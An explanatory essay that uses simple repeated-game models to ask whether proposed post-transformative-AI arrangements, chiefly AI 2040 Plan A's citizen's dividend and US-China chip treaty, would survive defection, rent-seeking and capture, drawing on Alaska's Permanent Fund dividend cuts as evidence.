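# Would proposed societies after transformative AI withstand defection, rent-seeking and capture?

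## The proposals, and what it takes for an arrangement to hold

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines it more strictly, as AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than people can, without human help. No such AI exists yet. If it arrives and firms adopt it, most people will no longer be able to earn a living by selling their labor.

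Growiec and colleagues trace what this would do to incomes. Income from work is spread fairly widely because everyone has exactly one brain, while capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. They cite American Gini coefficients (0 means everyone has the same, 1 means one person has everything) of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In their model, once AI can do every essential task, the share of national income that goes to human work falls towards zero, and the share that goes to the owners of physical capital, especially computer chips and robots, rises towards one. If even some essential tasks still need people, the wage share settles above zero.

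Most proposals for life after transformative AI are written for the harsher case, and they fall into roughly seven families. Some call for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, without conditions. Others call for universal basic capital, which would give every citizen income-producing assets such as shares. AI companies have promised to pass on profits above some ceiling. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two more: self-governing communities that anyone may leave, and AI agents that bargain on each person's behalf so easily that very large groups can strike deals. Other proposals would use AI to assist public decisions. In Japan, the political party Team Mirai already collects citizens' problems through an AI chatbot and turns them into law, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's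 *Supercooperation* (2026). Finally, some people would put a trustworthy AI in charge. The writer Ruxandra Teslo reports in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that many people in San Francisco's AI circles count this among the better outcomes.

Few people have studied whether any of these would last. One early attempt was a workshop that David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised on 14 July 2025. Schaeffer attended and took notes on it in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025). AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most mental work, and an equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Afterwards Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute, for *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025), that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which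 human interests are respected after AGI. The organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) describes the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

Not all the speakers were pessimistic. Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly, and Liam Patell answered that if only two states compete, an equilibrium exists in which citizens keep their welfare. That result offers limited reassurance, since the world has almost two hundred states. The third workshop, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, had three themes: political economy, the role of AI, and cultural and moral change. Under the first, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) lists the questions of how political systems can adapt when humans are no longer necessary and whether any equilibrium preserves human values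 that do not help anyone compete.

### Where ordinary people's leverage came from

Leverage is a group's power to hurt those who break promises to it, whether by striking, voting, revolting or leaving. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have had a lot of leverage without noticing, because the economy and the state could not run without them.

Wages are the clearest example. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century. Employers pay because they need the work, which is also why strikes hurt them. Governments that tax wages have a similar reason to care about their citizens, since they collect more when people are educated and willing to pay. Rulers also depend on the families their soldiers and police come from. Soldiers can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government, and even a totalitarian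 ruler needs people to staff the security services.

AI could weaken each of these. A firm can replace strikers with software. A government can fund itself from the profits of AI companies, as some already do from oil, and its rulers may then neglect people they do not need. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could let a government break up a revolt before it starts. People would still have the legal right to vote, but rulers who lose an election have to leave office only if somebody can force them out.

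Kulveit and colleagues argue from mechanisms and historical parallels. They have no direct test, since no country has ever run without its people's labour. The speed of the change also matters a lot. Growiec and colleagues think a shortage of robots may favour manual workers for a while, since manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work. Electricians might still be able to win a strike some years after accountants no longer could. But the proposals are supposed to keep working after manual workers lose that power too, so they have to do without much of the leverage that kept older bargains in place.

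### Defection, rent-seeking and capture

Defection is when someone breaks an arrangement's rules because they gain more that way than by keeping them. For example, four flatmates agree to take turns cleaning the kitchen, and one stops because the kitchen stays fairly clean anyway.

Rent-seeking is spending effort to gain a larger share of existing wealth instead of producing more. For example, taxi owners may lobby the city council to freeze the number of licences, which raises fares without providing any more rides. No one has to break a rule, so rent-seeking is harder to spot than defection. Growiec and colleagues predict something like it for a basic income funded by taxes on capital. The owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their own income. Suppose national income grows by 20% a year and the payment by 10%, and the payments together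 start at a fifth of national income. After twenty years of annual rises, each cheque would be almost seven times as large as the first, but the payments together would have shrunk to about 3.5% of national income.

Capture happens when a faction gains control of an institution that was supposed to serve everyone. For example, the owners of an apartment block might elect a committee to hire repair firms. A roofer's relatives win the seats, and from then on every job goes to the roofer. The committee still meets and follows its rulebook, but it now serves the roofer's interests instead of the owners'.

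### Rules that make honesty pay

Economists who design rules want them to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each participant does best by acting as the designer intends. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1972. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes a strict version, in which reporting your private information truthfully is your best choice whatever anybody else does.

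The sealed second-price auction has this property. Each bidder secretly writes down one price. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a clock is worth $100 to Ann. If she writes $80 and her strongest rival writes $90, she loses a clock she could have had for $90. If the rival writes $60, she pays $60 whether she wrote $80 or $100, so the low bid saved her nothing. If she writes $120 and the rival writes $110, she wins and pays $10 more than the clock is worth to her. Writing $100 is never worse than writing anything else.

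All this takes an honest auctioneer for granted. One who opens the envelopes early can see Ann's $100 and slip in an invented bid of $99. Hurwicz made this gap the subject of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). Mechanism design, the field he founded, usually considers only the "legal" moves that the rules allow, and takes for granted some machinery that carries out the result. In the true game people can also make illegal moves. Hurwicz therefore denied that an equilibrium enforces itself merely because no legal move beats it. If nobody can put the rules into effect, he said, "even the most attractive mechanism remains a utopia", and his example was Social Security, which needs people to check claims and collect the money. (Who then guards the enforcer is a further problem.)

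The people who pick the rules won't necessarily pick good ones. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) points out that they can be expected to choose rules that suit themselves.

An arrangement is self-enforcing when nobody able to break it gains by breaking it, so it needs no outside enforcer. This is a much stronger requirement than incentive compatibility because, in an auction for example, it must hold for the auctioneer as well as the bidders.

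### One game, worked through

Arrangements can hold without an outside enforcer when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, because those harmed by a breach can punish it later. Suppose a faction strong enough to break an arrangement, such as the owners of the main AI companies or a ruling party, gets benefits worth 10 a year by honouring it. Breaking it would bring 30 once but only 4 a year afterwards, because the people it cheated would strike, boycott or vote against it.

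Whether breaking pays depends on how much the faction cares about the future. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on next year's payoff, so that with w = 0.9 a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. The payoff two years away counts for w times w, and so on. Honouring the arrangement forever is then worth

10 + 10w + 10w² + … = 10/(1 − w)

and breaking it is worth

30 + 4w + 4w² + … = 30 + 4w/(1 − w).

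Multiplying both payoffs by (1 − w) shows that honouring the bargain is at least as good as breaking it when 10 ≥ 30 − 26w, or when w is at least 20/26, about 0.77. A faction with w = 0.77 discounts future money at 30% a year, which is very impatient, so most factions would keep this bargain.

If the excluded lose their leverage because they can no longer strike, the faction keeps 9 a year after the breach instead of 4. The same calculation gives 10 ≥ 30 − 21w, which raises the threshold for w to 20/21, or about 0.95. The bargain then holds only if the faction is patient, with a discount rate of 5% a year or less. If the faction keeps 10 or more a year after the breach, no weight below 1 is enough to stop it from breaking the arrangement.

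Insecurity works in the same direction. A patient faction with w = 0.95 that has an 80% chance each year of staying in power, and gets nothing once it is out, behaves as if w were 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. This is just below what even the easy version of the game requires.

Optimists have a serious reply. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sets out the argument that AI could make everyone so rich that fighting over a larger slice is a bad trade. In the game, that means the faction values the one-time haul at much less than 30. Put it at 12, and the thresholds drop:

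| Faction's yearly payoff after breaking | Weight needed if breaking brings 30 | Weight needed if breaking brings 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 10 or more | none is enough | none is enough |

Abundance helps a good deal in the first two rows and not at all in the last. It also helps only if the faction wants wealth for what it buys. A faction that wants to rule, or to be ahead of everyone else, may still value the haul at 30. The temptation also comes before the wealth does, and the survey raises the question of what would prevent a last scramble for position before abundance arrives.

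The game leaves out the important possibility that a faction may later become impossible to punish. A faction that expects to be beyond punishment in ten years can honour the arrangement until then and break it afterwards. This is a commitment problem, in which people do not believe a promise because the party making it will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

Political economists have studied an older version of this problem. In the model in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which builds on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's work, an elite decides how much to share with a population that could revolt. The threat alone leads the elite to share just enough to make revolt not worthwhile, so no revolt happens. But the threat is temporary, and once it passes, promises made under it are no longer credible. The elite can make its promise believable by building it into institutions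 that outlast the crisis, such as the vote and constitutional social rights.

Applied to transformative AI, the model implies that "exactly enough" falls towards nothing if machines can put down any revolt. The old remedy is still available, and it is a reason to fix an arrangement in law early, while people still have leverage. But a constitution needs judges, officials and soldiers who will act on it, and AI may take over some of those jobs.

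### Four questions for any arrangement

The numbers in the game were invented. In a real arrangement the same quantities take some digging to find, and four questions do most of the work:

1. Who is able to break it? Usually this is a short list: the government of the day, the owners of the machines, or whoever controls the AI that runs the scheme.
2. What would they gain? A fund that one vote in parliament can empty is a bigger temptation than assets spread over millions of accounts.
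3. Who would punish them, and why would they bother? Strikers lose wages and protesters risk prison, so a threat counts only if the people making it would really carry it out.
4. What evidence is there? A dividend that has survived decades of budget fights tells us more than a plan nobody has tried, and for an untried plan the nearest thing that people have actually lived under is usually the best guide.

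## AI 2040's citizen's dividend and the treaty behind it

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, one of the most detailed plans for living with transformative AI. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended either in human extinction or in a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story of how the United States and China could avoid both. In it, the American government pays every adult a dividend that reaches about a million dollars a year. The authors call the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", and in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) they put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

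The money for the dividend comes from permits that are valuable only because a treaty limits their number, so whether the dividend would last depends first on whether the treaty would.

### The plan, step by step

The scenario begins in the late 2020s, when AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. The fear is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces still better AI. Neither the United States nor China slows down alone, because each expects the other to carry on and gain a dangerous lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that this ends when an American president proposes joint regulation and China accepts.

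The treaty controls chips, because training a powerful AI takes huge numbers of specialised ones, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. The two governments first order those companies to sell new chips only to licensed buyers. Then they track down the existing chips, most of which sit in data centres the size of small cities, and follow sales records to find the rest. AI 2040 estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, the governments move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors check monitoring equipment that shows what the other side's chips are doing. Engineers would need a year or two to get that equipment ready, and it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

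Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba then go back to training models, but under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and at the same rate. The companies must also publish their training methods, though not the finished models. The authors call this total research transparency. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts, and for several years a vast number of these AIs work on how to make more powerful AI trustworthy. (Around 2040 the governments hand them the final say over things like nuclear weapons.)

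### Where a million dollars each would come from

In AI 2040, expert-level AI takes most office jobs, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans do paid work. Voters respond by creating the citizen's dividend, a universal basic income. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also proposed a tax-funded income in a 2026 policy essay, but Plan A funds the dividend mainly through cap and trade. Governments agree to cap how much new computing power and how many robots the world may build, so that no economy more than doubles in a year. Firms need permits to build, and they pay a lot for them because they want to build far more than the cap allows. The American government hands out most of the fees. A permit fee is easier to collect than a tax on profits, because a firm that does not pay cannot build.

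The government pegs the dividend to compute, meaning computing power, because the prices of most other things are collapsing. As chip production grows, so does the cheque. Reports differ on how fast it grows:

| Source | First payment | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | $25,000 (2033) | $1.6 million | not given |
| Benzinga | $45,000 (2032) | $1 million | $10 million |

Benzinga's news article *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario directly. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, with two of the authors, also gives a million dollars a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. Alexander's figures may come from an earlier draft or from a different adjustment for falling prices.

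A rough calculation also favours the lower figure. If American national income is $40 trillion in 2031 and grows at about the scenario's pace (50% in 2032, 85% in 2033 and 100% in each of the next two years), it reaches about $444 trillion in 2035. Paying a million dollars to each of 270 million adults would cost $270 trillion, or 61% of national income. Paying them $1.6 million each would cost $432 trillion, leaving almost nothing for building the next year's machines.

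The scenario depends on this growth, which many people doubt. Séb Krier, a critic who works at an AI company, does not expect 50% growth in 2032. He thinks the scenario moves much too fast from AI that can do a task to robots that firms can legally and reliably use in place of nearly all workers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the real disagreement is about whether AI will ever be able to run the robot and chip factories without people, since explosive growth follows fairly directly if it can. But the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls the project's economic model "relatively scrappy" and points out that its authors are not economists.

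The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the growth figures are too optimistic but that the plan would survive lower ones. That seems right for the treaty but less clear for the dividend, because firms pay a high price for permits only if they want to build much faster than the cap allows. If robots are slow and unreliable, the fees could be small while office workers are losing their jobs.

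### What the authors assume and what they work out

AI 2040 stipulates that America makes only good choices, while everyone else does what their interests would lead them to do, including cheating. When a Lawfare interviewer joked that this was convenient, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's best-known author, defended it as "scenario scrutiny". Many plans turn out to be unworkable when somebody thinks through what carrying them out would involve, and he wanted to test this one in that way.

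AI 2040 assumes that Washington behaves well but requires China's decisions to make sense, so it is a reasonable test of the treaty. It argues that China would sign because China also fears losing control of AI, and because an enforced tie is attractive to the country that is behind. But the dividend depends on Washington's good behaviour, so the scenario gives no evidence that an American government would keep paying the dividend if it no longer wanted to.

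*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China may not think it needs one of the most invasive treaties in history. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China did catch up, its reason to sign would weaken but America's would grow.

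### Could either country cheat?

If the treaty finds 98.5% of chips, AI 2040 assumes the worst case for the other 1.5%, in which China hides all of them and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. Alexander reports the authors' estimate that this project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

AI 2040 estimates that cutting compute tenfold makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. A project with 1.5% of the chips has about 67 times less compute than one with all of them. If the same rule holds that far down, its intelligence explosion would be about 26 times slower, so one that takes six months with every chip would take about thirteen years. At the ends of the range, it would take about five years or about 22. Five years would be a serious problem because the plan needs to hold for at least a decade.

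Quitting the treaty openly is a bigger danger than hiding chips. The world keeps building data centres while the ceiling holds, and Kokotajlo thinks that a race restarting after a breakdown could have ten or a hundred times as much compute as it would have had without the deal. By the same rule, a six-month explosion would then take between five days and a month. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares this to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire. Because research is published, a country that quits could also start using any dangerous training methods regulators had banned, all at once.

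AI 2040 proposes to deter defection from the treaty through mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the treaty collapses, America and Canada try to seize the Chinese centres, and China destroys them to keep America from getting them. The roles are reversed in Mongolia. Both countries end up with roughly the compute they had before the treaty, so neither gains much by leaving it.

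In the terms of the game in the previous section, this cuts the one-time haul from breaking the deal. It also creates new reasons to worry about the other side. *Is it Actually a Deal?* raises several:

- China might depend less on AI chips than America does, and could come out ahead by triggering the destruction on purpose.
- Beijing might fear that an erratic American president would trigger it for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.
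- Radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no similar signal that an intelligence explosion has begun, and experts would probably disagree about whether one had.

The treaty also has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents shout and threaten until they agree. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure if somebody proposed it. He argued that even case-by-case bargaining beats having no treaty.

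Past agreements suggest that the treaty might not last. Alexander notes that the START treaties between America and Russia held for a few decades before expiring in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, *AI 2040* gives Plan A about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that is a risk of about 6.3% a year. In the game, a government that puts a weight of 0.95 on next year would then act as if the weight were 0.95 × 0.937, or about 0.89. That is above the 0.77 needed to keep it honest when punishment is strong, but below the 0.95 needed when punishment is weak.

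### Competition over how to treat citizens

Both countries could keep every rule about chips and still stop paying their citizens. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe explain how competition could push them to do so. A state that spends heavily on things that add nothing to its power falls behind rivals that don't, until it copies them or loses to them. Spending on citizens used to add to a state's power, because healthy, educated people made its factories and armies stronger. Once machines do that work, a dividend takes money without adding to military strength.

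When economies grow as fast as they do in the scenario, even a slightly slower growth rate soon leaves a country well behind. Suppose two countries with equally large economies could each double them every year, but paying a dividend cuts one country's growth to 90% a year. After ten years its economy would be about 60% as large as its rival's, and after twenty years about 36%.

In a repeated game, Liam Patell's reply that citizens can keep their welfare seems to work more easily for two competing states than for two hundred. With two, each can pay its citizens until the other cuts payments, then cut its own, so the first to cut gets only a brief head start. With two hundred, each may hope that nobody will notice its cut, and a state that retaliates also looks like a threat to those that kept paying.

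Plan A comes close to Patell's case, since America and China make the decisions and other countries have little say. The treaty's cap on growth, one doubling a year, helps a lot because a country that stopped paying its citizens could not use the savings to grow faster than the cap, but it could still spend them on weapons. AI 2040 leaves open whether the treaty should limit AI weapons, since a ban would reward whoever broke it in secret and the lack of one could start an arms race.

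### Why a promise can lapse when the threat does

Within a country, there is no rival government to retaliate if the dividend is cut, so the dividend depends on citizens' leverage. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the account of elites and revolts described in the previous section to explain why nineteenth-century European elites gave poorer men the vote instead of just promising them money.

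How much a promise is worth depends on how often people are able to revolt. Suppose they can revolt this year, and that doing so would bring them an income worth 4 a year forever. The elite offers 10 a year to prevent it. This is much better for the people, if it lasts. But in quiet years nobody can make the elite pay, so it won't. People can count on 10 this year, and on 10 in any later year only if they are able to revolt again, which happens with probability q. If they put a weight of 0.9 on next year, the two choices are worth

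revolt: 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40

accept: 10 + q × 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 10 + 90q.

Accepting the elite's promise of payment is better than revolting when q, the frequency with which people can threaten the elite, is at least one third. A promise is therefore enough for people who can make that threat every other year, but not for people who can make it once in a generation, even though a lasting payment of 10 a year would be far better for them than revolt and might cost the elite less than a revolution. Giving them the vote solves the problem because voters can also demand payment in years when they can't threaten revolt.

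AI that can replace strikers and police crowds pushes q towards zero. The promise is then worth 10, a single year's payment, while revolt is worth 40. Once machines can defeat a revolt, citizens can no longer get the 40 by revolting either.

On Plan A's timeline, the dividend begins in 2032 or 2033 and nearly all paid work is gone by 2036–37. Americans would have about four years in which strikes still hurt, and after that they would rely on votes and courts. Kokotajlo warns that governments have less reason to care about people who are "just mouths to feed", and his team hopes that slower progress will give the public time to organise. But the treaty punishes breaches of the rules on AI and doesn't cover the payments, so neither country would lose a data centre for cutting its citizens' dividend.

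By the rough figures above, a government that halved the dividend in 2035 would also save $135 trillion a year, more than four times the size of the American economy today. Governments have cut actual dividends to save much less money.

People outside America have even less protection. Benzinga reports that the scenario's American government also pays about four billion adults in other countries, excluding China, an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. That is a hundredth of what an American gets. They cannot vote in American elections, and Alexander calls their countries' part in the treaty a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary.

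Surveillance could weaken voters as well. The inspectors' equipment would make it technically easy for governments to read what passes through AI systems, which by then would carry nearly all business and politics. The plan sets aside some chips for AI services that store no records of users' conversations. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the full guarantee covers the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while services with no such protection may use up to 100 billion, a million times as many. The same critique points out that the plan has elaborate penalties for cheating on the treaty but no comparable ones for a government that drops the privacy rule.

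A reader who commented on that critique argued more generally that any plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version that leaves power with the people who carry it out, and that those people would prefer the second version. The author who replied to the critique accepted that the two governments might start with Plan A and drift towards a more authoritarian version. He answered that every other plan has the same problem, and that Plan A at least puts advanced AI in the hands of more companies and countries and lets the public see how they train it. That is a fair defence of Plan A against the other plans on offer, but it doesn't make the dividend any harder to cut.

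### Does abundance make promises easy to keep?

Optimists would argue that fighting over a larger share isn't worthwhile once everyone is rich. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls such a future Paretotopia, after "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

We can test this with the game from the previous section. The faction received 10 a year for keeping the bargain, or 30 once for breaking it and 4 a year afterwards, so it needed a weight of at least (30 − 10)/(30 − 4), or 0.77, to keep the bargain. If everybody becomes a hundred times richer, the payoffs become 1,000, 3,000 and 400, and the threshold is 2,000/2,600, which is still 0.77. The threshold stays the same because the gain from breaking the bargain and the loss afterwards both grow a hundredfold.

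Becoming a hundred times richer doesn't change the threshold even under logarithmic utility, which economists often use to reflect that an extra dollar matters less to a billionaire than to a pauper. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth is worth the same amount, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. This lowers the threshold from 0.77 to ln(30/10)/ln(30/4), or 0.55. It stays at 0.55 as people get richer because multiplying every payoff by a hundred adds the same amount of satisfaction to each, leaving the differences between them unchanged.

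Abundance does help if wants reach satiety, a point beyond which more wealth is of no use. Suppose the faction cannot use more than 1,000 a year. After the hundredfold growth, it gets 1,000 a year by keeping its word. Breaking its word could bring in 3,000, but the extra would be of no use to it, and punishment would leave it with only 400.

| What the faction wants | Weight needed today | Weight needed when everyone is 100 times richer |
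|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Every doubling counts equally | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Nothing above 1,000 a year is of use | 0.77 | 0 |

Plenty of people could probably be satisfied in this way when it comes to food, houses and medicine. Power is different, because it depends on having more than others. Alexander gives the example of America growing 150% a year while China grows 100%. After ten years both countries would be extremely rich, but the ratio of America's economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start, and America could easily crush China. This is why the scenario needs a cap on growth as well as on AI.

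Multiplying every payoff by a hundred may also be unfair to Drexler, since fighting could destroy the new wealth. Suppose cooperation brings 1,000 a year, while breaking the deal brings 30 once from the old economy and 4 a year after that. Anyone who wants money would then keep the deal. Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to put America and China in this position, because whoever quits loses the data centres that produce the growth.

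A government that stops paying the dividend keeps its data centres. If the dividend takes 61% of national income, as it would on the rough figures for 2035, abolishing it raises the share left for other uses from 39% to 100% every year. That puts the faction in the last row of the previous section's table, where no amount of patience is enough to stop it from defecting, unless voters or courts can still punish it. Abundance therefore gives the people who run America much less reason to keep their promises to the public than it gives China and America to keep their promises to each other.

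### Who would do it, and who would stop it

The most common political objection is that no American government would choose this plan. Friedman argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't "simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". Mowshowitz replies "Not with that attitude" to people who say that America or China would never do it, and tells them to find an alternative. He also thinks the American government's response to recent AI systems would have sounded just as fantastical a few months before it happened.

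*AI 2040* predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which stand to lose their lead and much of their short-run profit. According to *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1's unofficial guide to the scenario, it doesn't explore this opposition because it already assumes that America acts well. Instead of a political fight, the story has trustworthy AI forecasters persuade voters and politicians that the recommended policies will work. But a company about to lose trillions of dollars may understand the forecast and still lobby against the policy.

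Others worry more about the government than the companies. Krier thinks the plan gives the state the tools for deep repression, and points out that governments committed most of the worst abuses of the past. The authors reply that an American president can already commandeer an AI company under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, or use export controls to cut off the company's sales. They say Plan A would at least let everybody see what the government sees. In the discussion below that reply, one of them conceded that the plan would involve governments more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects their involvement to go badly.

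AI 2040's answer to Krier also raises a difficulty for the dividend. A president with that much power over AI companies may find it more tempting to take the money directly than to collect fees and pass them on. A reader of the plan's announcement asked why a government that feared superintelligence would leave it in private hands, when a takeover would be simpler to explain to voters who dislike AI companies. AI 2040 does not propose nationalisation, but it relies on the government's good sense to avoid it.

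AI 2040 acknowledges that much of its domestic side is unfinished. Its writers describe themselves as much more knowledgeable about AI than about politics, and they ask for proposals for a regulator that would resist capture and that existing powers would still be willing to create. They expect tens of trillions of dollars of pressure from industry to avoid regulation.

Some of that pressure would fall on the fees that pay for the dividend. Regulators can compare chips by calculations per second, but AI 2040 identifies no similar measure for robots. Someone would have to decide whether a self-driving tractor counts as one robot, half a robot or none. Every firm that builds machines would want its own to count for less, and each firm that succeeded would slightly reduce everyone's dividend without breaking any rule.

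## Universal payments that already exist: Alaska and Iran

No country has yet made a universal basic income permanent, as Growiec and colleagues point out, but Alaska and Iran have come fairly close. Since 1982, Alaska has used its oil wealth to pay nearly all its residents an equal yearly sum. Iran began paying nearly all its people an equal monthly sum in 2010. Both payments later lost much of their value, in quite different ways.

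### What Alaska's constitution protects

In 1976, when Alaska expected large oil revenues, its voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties, and of some related income, must go into the fund. The state can use this money, called the principal, only for investments that produce income, and spending it would require another constitutional amendment.

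The rules for the investment income are much looser. It goes to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", so the legislature decides what happens to it. In practice it goes into the earnings reserve, which lawmakers can spend through the ordinary budget. At the end of June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to APFC (2026), the state corporation that manages it. Of that, $59.4 billion was principal and $14.4 billion was gains on the principal's investments that the corporation had not yet cashed in. That left roughly $18 billion that lawmakers could spend.

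The dividend rests on ordinary law. The legislature's first version, in 1980, paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, and the US Supreme Court struck it down as unequal treatment. In 1982 the state instead paid everyone $1,000. From then on it used a formula that is still on the books:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five years and take 21% of it, which is slightly more than one average year's income.
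2. Set aside half of that for dividends.
3. Divide it equally among eligible residents, including children, after some small adjustments.

The dividend campaigner Brad Keithley calculates in *What would the amount of the PFD have been* (PFD stands for Permanent Fund Dividend) that for 2016 the first step gives $2.758 billion and the second $1.379 billion. Divided among about 638,000 recipients, the second amount is a little over $2,000 each. Averaging over five years stops one bad year in the markets from wiping out the cheque, and the payment grows as the fund does.

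### One vote against a cut, and one veto that made it

Alaska had no state income tax or sales tax in 1999, and the governor and legislature wanted some of the fund's income to pay for public services. Under the plan they put to voters, dividends would be at least $1,700 in 1999 and 2000, then fall to about $1,340 and grow with the fund from there, according to Alaska Legislature documents. The Democratic governor and most members of the Republican-controlled legislature backed it, as Reuters reported in the Deseret News. Voters rejected it by 153,996 to 30,994, or 83% to 17%, according to Ballotpedia's *1999 ballot measures*. The vote was only advisory, but politicians left the dividend formula alone for another 17 years.

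In June 2016, when Alaska was badly short of money, Governor Bill Walker used a line-item veto to cut the transfer for dividends from $1.362 billion to about $696 million. A line-item veto lets the governor reduce single amounts in a budget. Legislators met in July but never voted on an override, which would have needed the support of three quarters of them. Each Alaskan received $1,022. The formula would have paid $2,052, according to an opinion piece in the Alaska Watchman (2026).

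State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently dedicate the fund's income to dividends, which the state would then pay every year without a budget vote or the possibility of a veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The framers of Alaska's constitution had banned permanent earmarks, calling them "a fiscal evil", because they take spending out of the control of elected officials. The 1976 amendment made an exception to that ban, but the judges found that it covered only money going into the fund, not income coming out. They found no sign in the ballot text, the legislative hearings or the newspapers of 1976 that voters had understood it otherwise. Governor Jay Hammond, who campaigned for the fund, had written days before the vote that its income would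 be available for general spending.

The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". Legislators had already approved the money every year since 1982, apparently as a precaution against violating the constitution, and for 34 years the vote looked like a formality.

Under a 2018 law, the state has drawn a percentage of the fund's market value each year since the 2019 budget year and paid it into the general budget, as APFC's *Fund Financial History & Projections* (2020) explains. Walker had proposed limiting the draw to create a steady source of money for public services, according to the Peninsula Clarion. The law makes the fund harder to drain, but it also means that the dividend now comes out of the same budget as schools and health care. Some lawmakers want a new formula that gives a quarter of the draw to dividends and the rest to services,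 but the Juneau Empire reports that it has failed to become law.

### What Alaskans received

The payment figures below come from the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, except those for the last two years, which come from *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Brooks, 2025) and the Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

| Year | Paid per person | Formula amount | Share paid |
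|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | $2,052 | 50% |
| 2017 | $1,100 | $2,350 | 47% |
| 2018 | $1,600 | $2,982 | 54% |
| 2019 | $1,606 | $2,884 | 56% |
| 2020 | $992 | $2,895 | 34% |
| 2021 | $1,114 | $3,800 | 29% |
| 2022 | $3,284 | – | – |
| 2023 | $1,312 | – | – |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $3,640 | 47% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,892 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $3,650 | 33% |

The payment figures are official, but the formula amounts come from several sources, because no state agency seems to publish them every year. Alaska Dispatch News (2017) calculated the 2017 figure. Those for 2018 to 2021 come from a petition, *Alaskans receiving their full PFD* (2021), and are the least reliable. The 2024 figure is the amount paid plus the cut that Keithley reports in *The Legislature to Alaska families*. The last two are the governor's, as given by Radio Kenai and the Office of the Alaska Governor. Keithley (2026)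 puts the 2026 formula amount higher, at about $3,900, in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*. Keithley finds that the cuts averaged 52% of the formula amount over the nine years to 2024.

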